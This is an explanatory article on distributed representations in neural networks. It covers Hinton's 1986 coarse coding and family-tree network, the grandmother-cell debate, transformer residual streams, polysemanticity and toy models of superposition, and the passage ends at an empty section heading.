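# Distributed representations in neural networks: how features are spread over neurons, attention heads and layers

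## Background: what a distributed representation is, and the parts of a transformer

In a distributed representation, a neural network encodes each thing as a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in the patterns of many things. In a local representation, each thing has its own element. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) drew the contrast in these terms in *Distributed Representations*. Researchers used to call the elements units and now mostly call them neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, using weights set by training, and turns that sum into a single number, its activation.

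Here are four animals in a local code over four neurons and in a distributed code over two:

| Animal | Local code | Distributed code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| horse | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 |
| cat | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 |
| eagle | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 |
| wren | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 |

In the local code, an active third neuron is enough to identify an eagle, whereas identifying an animal in the distributed code requires reading both neurons. The distributed code needs half as many neurons, and the saving grows quickly with the number of items, since n on-off neurons have 2ⁿ patterns. However, it can become ambiguous when two animals appear together. A cat and an eagle produce 0 1 1 0 in the local code, which is unambiguous, but their distributed patterns add up to 1 1, the pattern for a horse. Hinton and colleagues thought the benefits of a distributed code often outweighed this drawback, partly because what a network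 learns about one item then carries over to items with similar patterns.

The two neurons of the distributed code happen to have meanings: the first is active for mammals, the second for large animals. So the code is distributed with respect to animals and local with respect to "mammal" and "large". Because whether a code is distributed depends on which concepts are considered, Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* defines a distributed representation as a many-to-many relation between two kinds of representation, such as concepts and neurons.

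The phrase "distributed representation" has caused some confusion because people use it for two different ways of saving neurons. A local code for sixteen items, four shapes in four colours, needs sixteen neurons, one per item. Eight neurons are enough if four stand for the shapes and four for the colours, and four are enough if each item gets an arbitrary binary pattern. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls the eight-neuron strategy composition and the four-neuron strategy superposition, and argues that they compete. Four on-off neurons can represent either four properties that occur in any combination or sixteen items that occur one at a time, but not both.

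### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the network design behind current language models. Such a model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector of d numbers, the embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron. Skip connections carry the vector around each block, so that the block's output adds to the vector and does not replace it:

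vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The vector at a token position is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added there. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel, because no processing happens in the stream itself and the layers affect one another only through it. A vector that layer 2 adds is still part of the sum at layer 20, unless a block in between adds its negative. They saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, perhaps to free space in the stream. Space does seem scarce. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP block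 typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The first 25 layers of a fifty-layer model together have about a hundred times as many.

An MLP block works on each token position separately. It multiplies the vector x by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function g to each of the resulting numbers on its own, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve the word "neuron" for the numbers that come out of g. If neuron u has activation n_u, the block's output is

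MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

where each w_u is a fixed vector that training has set. A neuron, then, adds its own vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation.

Attention heads move information between positions. A layer has several heads side by side, and their outputs add. For position i, a head computes

output_i = Σⱼ a_ij · xⱼW_OV, with a_i = softmax(xᵢW_QK Xᵀ / √d_h)

The sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones. X stacks the vectors at those positions as rows, and d_h is the size of the head, often 64 or 128, which is much smaller than d. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The matrix W_QK, called the query-key or QK circuit, determines the weights a_ij, which set where the head attends. The matrix W_OV, called the output-value or OV circuit, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

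Elhage and colleagues (2021) illustrate the separation between the QK and OV circuits with a single head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK circuit must make both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit must use "keep" to raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit acts only on the source token, whichever token attends to it, so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They found such errors frequently in one-layer models.

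### Features, directions and interference

Researchers describe the contents of these vectors in terms of features. Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", but no definition satisfies everyone. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reject "any function of the input" as too broad, since it admits mixtures like cat-plus-car, and "a property that humans understand" as too narrow, since a network may well use properties that no human has a name for. They tentatively prefer a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this definition is slightly circular. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current senses of the term (single neurons, directions, elements of a learned dictionary, nodes of a circuit)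 and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

Most work assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂, … and directions w₁, w₂, …, the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

A feature's direction may lie along the axis of one neuron, which is then dedicated to that feature, or it may be spread across many neurons. The assumption that features are directions has a good deal of support and some known exceptions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

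If the directions have length one and are at right angles, the dot product of h with w₁ is f₁. If w₁ and w₂ instead have a dot product of 0.2, the dot product of h with w₁ is f₁ + 0.2f₂. The extra term is interference, which makes an active second feature look like weak activity in the first.

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means storing more than d features in that space, so some of their directions must overlap. This can work when few features are active at once. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also require that some decoder can recover each feature to within a stated error, since otherwise any jumble of overlapping directions would count as superposition.

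A neuron or head is polysemantic if it responds to, or does, several unrelated things. The definition depends on what counts as unrelated. A neuron that is active for knives, forks and spoons is presumably a cutlery neuron, while one that is active for dice and poetry is polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses both examples and acknowledges that the line between them is currently subjective. Barez and colleagues also ask for causal evidence that changing the neuron's activation alters the network's behaviour with respect to both things.

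Dictionary learning, a common method in this literature, searches for feature directions that nobody has specified in advance. Given many activation vectors h, it looks for a matrix D, whose columns are the candidate directions, such that h ≈ Dz with only a few non-zero entries in z. D usually has many more columns than h has dimensions. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to compute z from h and to reconstruct h from z. A transcoder is similar but is trained to predict a layer's output from its input, and a crosscoder learns one shared set of features for several layers. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary learning can return interpretable features even when there is no superposition, so success with any of these methods does not establish superposition.

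Ablation tests what a part of the network does. The experimenter replaces the activation of a neuron, a head or a direction with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input, and measures the change in the network's output. Ferrando and colleagues describe two ways this can mislead. The replacement value may never occur in normal operation, so some of the measured change comes from the unusual value itself. Later parts of the network may also compensate for the loss, so that an important part appears to do nothing. Compensation is a particular problem when studying functions that several parts share.

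### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

It is tempting to go straight from polysemantic neurons to superposition. A case with two features and two neurons is enough to block the inference. Let the activations be

n₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

n₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

Both neurons respond to both features, so if f₁ stands for dice and f₂ for poetry, both neurons are polysemantic. If f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 1, the activations are about 2.83 and 1.41. Their sum divided by √2 is 3, and their difference divided by √2 is 1, which recovers the original values. This works for any values, because (n₁ + n₂)/√2 = 2f₁/2 = f₁, and likewise for f₂. The feature directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Their dot product is zero, so the two features fit in two dimensions without interference, and there is no superposition.

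The construction rotates the axes by 45 degrees and flips one sign. Rotation preserves the angles between feature directions but changes which neurons respond to which features. Shi and colleagues use such a rotation to argue that superposition should be defined in terms of feature directions. The formal criterion in *Toy Models of Superposition* also uses feature directions. Elhage and colleagues make them the columns of a matrix W and speak of superposition only if WᵀW is not invertible. In this example WᵀW is the identity matrix, so there is no superposition. Olah mentions rotated codes as a third, trivial sense of "distributed" and sets them aside.

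How surprising mixed responses are depends on where in the network they occur. One can rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that interacts with it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream's axes are therefore not special (it has no "privileged basis"), and mixed responses along them are to be expected.

Inside an MLP block, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the rotation can cause errors there. Suppose g is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. With f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1, the rotated code gives activations of 0.71 and −0.71. ReLU changes these to 0.71 and 0, and the old readout then returns one half for each feature, which is wrong for both. This gives some reason to expect training to line features up with neurons, so polysemantic MLP neurons are more surprising than polysemantic coordinates of the residual stream. Even so, they do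 not prove that there are more features than neurons. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose although the features did not outnumber the neurons.

Superposition does imply polysemanticity, because if a layer encodes more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must help encode several of them. But *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* notes that superposition is harder to demonstrate, since a conclusive case requires identifying more features than there are neurons, while a single neuron is enough to show polysemanticity.

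### Three claims about trained networks

When people say that a trained network's representations are distributed, they may be making any of these claims:

1. One part has several functions. A neuron responds to unrelated things, or an attention head does unrelated jobs.
2. Several parts share one function, and no single neuron or head carries all of it.
3. One feature extends over layers. It may persist from the layer that first computed it, or several layers may build it jointly.

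In the rotation example each neuron serves two features and each feature uses two neurons, but these two properties can occur separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a hypothetical layer of 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. A text is rarely both, and the residual stream already holds the information about which it is, so later layers can distinguish which feature made a neuron active. All 100 neurons are polysemantic, and there are 200 features in superposition, yet each feature depends on only one neuron. The paper acknowledges that one could call the neuron and the context signal together a distributed code. Conversely, ten identical copies of a French-detecting neuron share a function, although none of them has a second one. Evidence that an attention head has three functions is therefore not evidence that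 other heads contribute to any of them. Testing that requires a separate experiment, such as ablating the heads singly and then together.

The claim that a feature is spread over layers is also ambiguous. If a feature has strength 1 in the residual stream at layer 10, layer 2 may have added all of it, or layers 2, 5 and 8 may have added 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 along the same direction. Whatever is added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so finding a feature at many depths is weak evidence that many layers helped compute it. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring what each layer adds.

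## Hinton's networks of 1986: coarse coding and the family trees

The case for distributed representations and an early warning about interpreting networks both date from a time when researchers could print all of a network's weights on one page. Hinton and colleagues made this case in a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), whose title is the source of the later term "PDP models". In the same year, Hinton published a small network that learned a distributed code from facts about two families.

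### Memory as the completion of patterns

A conventional computer stores each item at an address and needs that address to retrieve it. People can retrieve an item from a partial description of its content, even if some of the description is wrong. The chapter's example is an intelligent actor who is also a politician, and most American readers in 1986 could probably name Ronald Reagan from that description.

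In a distributed memory, a partial description switches on some of the units, their connections switch on others, and the activity settles into the pattern that best fits the description. To store a new item, the network changes its connection strengths so that the units' influences on one another keep the item's pattern stable. An inactive pattern is not present anywhere in the network, but the connections can re-create it. Each connection helps to store many patterns, so no single place holds a given memory.

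Hinton and colleagues treat each unit as a "microfeature" of an item and each connection as a weak rule for inferring one microfeature from another. A stable pattern violates these rules less than neighbouring patterns do. On this account, as in human memory, there is no sharp line between recalling something and reconstructing it plausibly. The network may settle into a pattern it never received, which is stable only because storing other items changed the connections.

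### Generalisation and interference

Because items share units, learning about one changes how the network responds to others. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by strengthening connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern. If the gorilla pattern contains some of those units, the network will also predict that gorillas like onions. In a local code, the gorilla unit has its own connections, which don't change, so the designer has to add a separate process to get the same effect.

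The network can later correct such a guess if all ape patterns share one part and differ in another. Suppose each ape activates two units, a shared "ape" unit and one of its own, and the prediction that it likes onions is the sum of their weights. All weights start at 0, and after each new fact the network changes the two active weights by equal amounts to remove the error.

| Fact learned | Weight of "ape" unit | Weight of chimpanzee unit | Prediction for gorillas | Prediction for chimpanzees |
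| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chimpanzees like onions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| gibbons do not | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| orangutans do not | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

The prediction for gorillas rises to 0.5 before the network has learned any fact about gorillas, then falls as it learns that the other apes dislike onions, though it stays above zero. Hinton and colleagues expect people's estimates to change the same way. But the prediction for chimpanzees also drops, from 1 to 0.625, although nothing about chimpanzees has changed. Repeating the three facts many times brings it back to 1, with weights of 0.25 for the shared unit and 0.75 for the chimpanzee unit.

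The chapter calls such side effects generalisation when they help and interference when they harm. Both arise because the patterns overlap, so using patterns at right angles to each other would remove both. In a large network, the harm to unrelated items can stay small if each new item changes very many weights very slightly, because the changes add up for the new pattern and mostly cancel for unrelated ones.

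Local codes have a different difficulty with new concepts, since each concept needs a spare unit that already has suitable connections. Among a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit connects to all six units in a particular set is one in a million. A distributed code needs only a new stable pattern over the existing units, although choosing a good pattern is hard.

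If "chimpanzee" and "onion" were patterns over exactly the same units, the network could not represent both at once. Hinton and colleagues therefore assign a separate group of units to each role, with one group for the animal that likes something and another for what it likes. They use the same idea to reconcile distributed codes with the evidence that different brain regions do different work. The patterns are distributed within each region, which makes the representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A finding that one region specialises in faces therefore does not show how that region encodes any particular face.

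### Coarse coding

A surprising result in the chapter concerns how many units are needed to locate a dot in a square. Ten units could encode the horizontal position and ten the vertical position, so that a dot activates one of each. With two dots, the four active units do not show which horizontal position belongs with which vertical one, a difficulty known as the binding problem. Using one unit for every combination solves it but requires 100 units for the same ten-by-ten grid. In k dimensions, the number of positions that such a local code can distinguish along each dimension grows only with the kth root of the number of units.

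Coarse coding gives each unit a large receptive field, the region in which a dot activates it, and lets these fields overlap. The dot must lie in the region shared by the fields of all the active units. Hinton illustrates this in his lecture with three coarse grids laid over a fine one. If the fine grid has 30 by 30 cells, a local code needs 900 units. A coarse grid, with cells three times as wide and high, needs about 100. Each coarse grid is shifted diagonally by one fine cell from the last, so a dot in each fine cell activates a different combination of three units. About 300 units in total can therefore locate the dot as accurately as the 900 units of the local code.

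For the general rule, the chapter assumes circular fields with centres scattered at random. It measures accuracy, a, by the number of different codes that appear as a dot moves in a straight line across the space.

1. The code changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a field, because a unit switches on or off.
2. The line passes through every field whose centre lies within one radius, r, of it, and crosses the edge of each such field twice.
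3. In a square with sides of length 1, these centres lie in a strip of width 2r, whose area is 2r. Of n fields, about 2nr have their centres in the strip, so the code changes about 4nr times.

In the plane, accuracy is therefore proportional to nr. In k dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder around the line, whose cross-section grows with r^(k−1), and the formula is

a ∝ n · r^(k−1)

With 100 units and a radius of 0.2, the code changes about 80 times as the dot crosses the square, ignoring fields that stick out over the edges. The local code with 100 units distinguishes ten positions. Halving the radius to 0.1 halves the number of changes to 40. The chapter uses six dimensions to describe a short edge at some position and angle in three-dimensional space, and in six dimensions doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. In one dimension the radius makes no difference, because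 an interval has two ends whatever its length.

A single active unit with a large field narrows down the position less than one with a small field. But a larger field has a longer edge, and the edges divide the square into distinguishable regions. The units also carry more information because they are active more often. A unit that is active with probability p carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

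bits, which reaches its maximum of 1 when p is one half. In the local code a randomly placed dot activates a given unit with probability 0.01, which gives 0.08 bits. A field of radius 0.2 covers about an eighth of the square, which gives a little over half a bit.

This derivation assumes units that switch on and off without error. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, analysed noisy neurons and also found that the effect of tuning width on accuracy depends on the dimension of the encoded variable. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, restricted the stimuli to a finite range and found that narrow tuning was better in one and two dimensions, while in three or more there was an optimal width. The chapter's gain from broad fields for a dot in a plane therefore does not hold in their model, but broadening the fields can still help in higher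 dimensions, up to the optimal width.

### When coarse coding fails

Coarse coding increases accuracy, meaning that a smaller movement of one dot changes the code, but it reduces resolution, meaning that two dots must be farther apart for the code to separate them. If two dots in the square are 0.1 apart and the fields have a radius of 0.2, about two thirds of the fields that contain one dot also contain the other, and an on-off unit responds the same way to one dot as to two. As more dots crowd together, many different arrangements activate the same units. The chapter's rule of thumb is that a field's diameter should be about the distance between dots that are present at the same time.

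Coarse coding thus needs sparse features, as superposition does. If features are so dense that the units of a local code are active half the time, those units already carry as much information as they can, and larger fields can only reduce it.

The code must also have the right effects on later units. If the active units' contributions add up, nearby dots will have similar effects because they activate similar sets of units. This suits many spatial tasks, but some tasks require neighbours to have different effects. The chapter gives the example of a tiny language in which strings consist of w or l, then i or e, then g or r, and only "wig" and "leg" are words. With one unit per letter, every string has its own pattern, so the code contains enough information to identify the words, but no set of weights lets a single output unit pick them out. The weights for "wig" and "leg" have the same total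 as the weights for "weg" and "lig", since both pairs use the same letters. If both words exceed the output unit's threshold, at least one of the non-words must exceed it too. Adding units for the letter pairs "wi" and "le" solves the problem.

### Arbitrary associations and the effects of damage

Hinton and colleagues chose the task of mapping spelling to meaning because it seems to favour local codes, which use one unit per word. Words with similar spellings often have unrelated meanings. In their scheme, each unit in a middle layer responds to a set of words, such as four-letter words that begin with "he", and supports every semantic feature that any of those words has. A semantic feature becomes active only if all the active middle units support it.

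The features of the correct meaning always pass this test. A wrong feature passes with probability

f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

where each word activates u middle units, each middle unit serves w words, and a proportion p of all words have the feature. The term (1 − p)^(w−1) is the probability that none of the other words in a unit's set has the feature, in which case that unit withholds its support. With u = 100, w = 200 and p = 0.01, f is about 5 in ten million, although there are only half as many middle units as words. If each unit serves 400 words, f jumps to 0.16. The scheme works well up to a certain load and then deteriorates quickly.

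They also trained a network with 30 letter units, 20 middle units and 30 semantic units on 20 three-letter strings with random meanings. Each middle unit could have represented one word, but training produced a distributed code. The network gave the correct meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit usually caused slightly more errors on several words, whereas in a local code the network would have lost one word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word.

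Adding noise to the middle units' connections reduced performance from 99.3% to 64.3%. The network then relearned much faster than it had originally learned from the same level of performance. Words that the researchers left out of the retraining also recovered, although their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. Retraining tends to remove the noise from all the weights because they all help to encode the retrained words. Hinton and colleagues regard this recovery as a qualitative signature of distributed representations. It provides direct evidence, which recordings of active units alone would not, that many words depend on the same connections.

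### The family-tree network

In many demonstrations of generalisation, the experimenter had chosen similar patterns for similar concepts. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, wanted the network to learn the patterns through training. He used two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with the same structure, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The network receives a person and a relationship and must produce whoever has that relationship to the person. Given "Colin" and "has-aunt", it should activate two output units, one for each of Colin's aunts. The twelve relationships are father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece, and the trees contain 104 instances of them.

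The network has five layers:

| Layer | Units | Function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 24 + 12 | one unit for each person and one for each relationship |
| Second | 6 + 6 | learned codes for the person and the relationship |
| Third | 12 | combinations of the two codes |
| Fourth | 6 | learned code for the answer |
| Output | 24 | one unit for each person |

The input code is local, with one unit per person, so the codes for any two people are equally similar. The second layer has only six units for 24 people, so it cannot give each person a separate unit. A unit whose weighted inputs add up to x has an activation of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which lies between 0 and 1.

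Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 instances by back-propagation, which works backwards from the output error to calculate how each weight affects it, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After 1,500 passes through the training set, every correct output unit had an activation above 0.8 and all the others were below 0.2. Hinton then tested the network on the four remaining instances, using an activation threshold of 0.5. The network got all four right when it started from one set of random weights, and three when it started from another. The test was very small, but a method based on direct correlations between input and output would have done badly on it, because none of the four people in the test questions had appeared with the correct answer during training, and all had appeared with other answers.

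The weights from the 24 people to the six units of the second layer show which people activate each unit. Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encodes a person's generation, with intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. The training data contained no labels for these properties. Most of the other units respond similarly whatever the person's nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart have very similar codes, and what the network learns about one tree helps it with the other. In all four test cases, the answer's counterpart in the other family also became slightly active.

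None of the six units for the first person encodes that person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. Each relationship term determines the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds no useful information. One of the six relationship units encodes only the sex of the answer. Hinton expected more pressure to encode the first person's sex if the terms included one such as "spouse", which leaves the sex of the answer open.

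Readable features allow later units to apply general rules, which Hinton calls micro-inferences. For example, a unit could become active when the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, such as "has-husband" in these families. The unit would then support "old" in the code for the answer. One such rule covers many statements, including some outside the training set.

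Like the two-neuron code for animals, the learned code is distributed with respect to people but roughly local with respect to their properties (nationality, generation and family branch). It is mostly what Olah calls composition. The meaning of at least three of the six units can be stated in a word or two, so the family trees are not evidence that single neurons are uninterpretable.

Part of this readability comes from weight decay. Hinton reduced each weight by 0.2% after every update to make the weights easier to interpret, and those that did little to reduce the error faded away. Without weight decay, the network had reached negligible error after 573 passes. Weight decay also sometimes gave two units very similar sets of weights, each at half strength. It is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and two weights of w/2 add w²/4 + w²/4 = w²/2 to that penalty, whereas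 one weight of w adds w². Several units can therefore share a function even when there is no shortage of units.

In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025, Hinton discussed a "tiny language model from 1985", evidently this network or a similar one. Its small size made it possible to see which features it learned, and he described today's large language models as its descendants.

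### The localist side

Hinton and colleagues accept that giving each concept its own unit provides a convenient "handle" on the concept. This makes the concept easy to name and helps the person who built the network know what its parts stand for. But they warn that people who have put in every connection by hand will tend to think that they understand the network. If its behaviour depends on the whole pattern of influences among the units, "this understanding can often be illusory". Local and distributed codes can also be hard to tell apart, because in many local models an active unit partly activates the units of similar concepts, so one concept produces activity across many units.

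Neuroscientists have a parallel dispute about "grandmother cells", neurons that each stand for one complex thing, such as a particular face. According to Roy's *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013), Jerry Lettvin introduced the term in 1969, though Konorski had already predicted such neurons. Barlow proposed in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons. Each would stand for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for, and rapid firing would indicate high certainty that the pattern is present. In this scheme, a percept may involve several neurons, but each has a readable meaning.

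The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers revived the stronger idea. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), he argued that localist models explain recordings from single neurons better than the distributed codes that PDP models often learn. In his version, a neuron stands for one familiar category but also responds, more weakly, to similar ones. Recognition occurs when the neuron's firing passes a threshold.

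Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied in 2010 that Bowers had conflated activity with knowledge. Their example is a model of reading that has units for letters in each position and units for whole words. The letter units are local for letters but distributed for words. The input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", so activity is spread out. But the knowledge that "time" is a word is stored in the connections of one unit, and removing that unit removes the word. Recordings of activity are therefore weak evidence about where knowledge is stored.

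The recordings also have limits. One study that Bowers cited found one neuron among 850 that responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. Plaut and McClelland object that it might also have responded to other faces, or to some detail that was distinctive only within that set. They also cite an estimate that each familiar pattern activates about two in a thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. The region has about a billion neurons, so about two million would respond to each object. A single neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 objects.

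They reject the idea that PDP models require dense activity and unreadable units. In their approach, these properties depend on learning, which tends to produce denser activity when similar inputs need similar outputs and sparser activity when they do not, as in recognising faces. They distinguish sparsity, the fraction of neurons active for a given thing, from what they call perplexity, the degree to which the things that activate a neuron are unrelated. A neuron can be rarely active and still respond to unrelated things. High perplexity is close to what later researchers call polysemanticity.

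Their main objection concerns which things should get a unit. Bowers presumably recognised his breakfast toast on a given morning without having seen that slice before. A unit for toast in general would cover it but would lose differences in bread or toasting that sometimes matter. If recognition instead draws on units for many remembered slices, many units share the knowledge and the code is no longer local. Overlapping patterns avoid this difficulty by encoding both what the slices share and how they differ.

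Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, replies that his theory covers only familiar categories that a person can identify. A particular tulip needs its own neuron only if the person can tell it from other tulips; otherwise a general tulip neuron is enough. Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019), in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, make the same point against studies that looked for selective responses to unfamiliar stimuli. This answers the objection that the brain would need a neuron for every slice of toast, but it does less to explain how people use differences within a category.

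Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models to better understand coding in the cortex*, has a good reply to the estimate of 50 to 150 objects. He and colleagues recorded from a model of reading with one unit for each of about 30,000 words. Each unit responded above its baseline to around 50 words, so that the unit for "dog" also responded to "log", "fog" and "jog". A count of 50 responses therefore cannot rule out a local code. But these words are similar, so the reply does not extend to a neuron that responds to 50 unrelated objects.

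Bowers also describes artificial networks that develop selective units through training. He and colleagues trained networks to hold several words in short-term memory at once, which can make overlapping patterns blend, as the cat and eagle patterns do in the two-neuron code. The units became more selective as this problem became harder, and one of 200 hidden units responded selectively to the word "cot". Networks that received one word at a time learned distributed codes under a range of conditions. An exception was a network trained on several photographs of each person, in which 16 of 500 hidden units each responded to a single face. Bowers and colleagues had not yet established whether this was due to the number of photographs per person or the nature of the images.

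## Features that share neurons: toy networks and small language models

When several things are present at once, their overlapping patterns blend. Olah's 2023 note attributes this problem to a limited supply of activity patterns, shared by composition (neurons for independent properties) and superposition (an overlapping pattern for each item).

### Why composition and superposition compete

A group of m on-off neurons can represent m features that combine freely, or 2ᵐ features that occur only one at a time. Many features fall between these cases because they can combine, but only a few are present at once. If at most three of a hundred features are active at once, there are 166,751 possible combinations. Eighteen neurons have 262,144 patterns, so by this count they would be enough. This is fewer neurons than free combination would require, because patterns otherwise reserved for combinations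 that hardly ever occur can be reused.

A code can have a different pattern for every item and still be hard for the next layer to read. Olah takes the codes for coloured shapes from Thorpe (1989) and considers what one neuron in the next layer could pick out with a weighted sum. With the local code, which has one neuron per coloured shape, it can pick out any set, such as black circles and white triangles without white circles or black triangles. It cannot pick out that set from the compositional code, for the same reason that no weights single out "wig" and "leg", though it can easily pick out everything black. For most colours, it cannot pick out everything of that colour from the dense code, which has only four neurons. The dense code also has no pattern for an item between two others, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

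In Thorpe's example of a mixed code, neurons A and B together represent green, and neurons D and E together represent square. Each neuron is polysemantic because it responds to several colours or several shapes, but the code can still represent any colour with any shape. Olah thinks it is more natural to treat the sums A + B and D + E as the features than to look for a meaning in each neuron.

Accounts of distributed representations often say that they help a network generalise to new cases and represent more features than it has neurons. Olah attributes the first benefit to composition and the second to superposition, so a network that gets more of one benefit tends to get less of the other.

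### A network with known features

Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, which makes it hard to show that they outnumber the neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues got around this by making up the features. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

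h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. Because the same matrix appears in both steps, the network reads a feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's own direction, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all features and inputs.

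One experiment used 20 features and five hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features, at right angles to one another, and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as features were usually active. As features became active less often, the network kept more than five and let their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones. The first overlaps were pairs of features in exactly opposite directions. A network with 80 features and 20 hidden dimensions behaved in much the same way.

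The ReLU matters because it can remove interference when a single feature is active. A linear network passes on all interference, and the resulting error always outweighs the gain from storing an extra feature. A ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias lets it remove small positive interference too. Some error remains when two or more features are active, but as S approaches 1, nearly all inputs with any active features have just one.

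### Three features in two neurons

The smallest case beyond opposite pairs has three features in two hidden neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each vector has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −½. Let the bias be zero and every active feature have strength 1.

| Active features | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU | Total squared error |
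| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| first and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When only one feature is active, the network reconstructs it exactly, whatever its strength. When two are active, it reconstructs each at half strength but still outputs zero for the third. When all three are active, they cancel, and the output is the same as for an input with no active features.

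Whether this is a good bargain depends on how rare the features are. If each is active with probability p, independently of the others, the expected error is

½ · 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a neuron each and always guess the average for the third, which gives an error of p(1 − p). For p = 0.01, the shared code has an error of about 0.00015 and the alternative 0.0099, about 65 times as much. The shared code has the lower error whenever p is below one third. Dropping a feature gives an error of roughly p, because the error occurs whenever the feature does, while sharing gives roughly p², because the error occurs only when features appear together.

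*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes two kinds of interference between features that share neurons. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the network must not register the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the network must recover both accurately. A nonlinear function can often remove alternating interference by discarding weak readings, so how much features can share neurons depends mostly on how often they occur together.

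The trained networks did produce triangles. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature takes up by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of its squared overlaps with all directions, including its own. In the triangle this is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. Features in opposite pairs get ½ and those in a pentagon ⅖. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, features clustered at these fractions and a few others. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat geometry was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), from the same research group, later reported that the geometry also depends on the length of training and the number of features. Rare features share dimensions even when they don't form exact polygons.

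### Compound words in early layers

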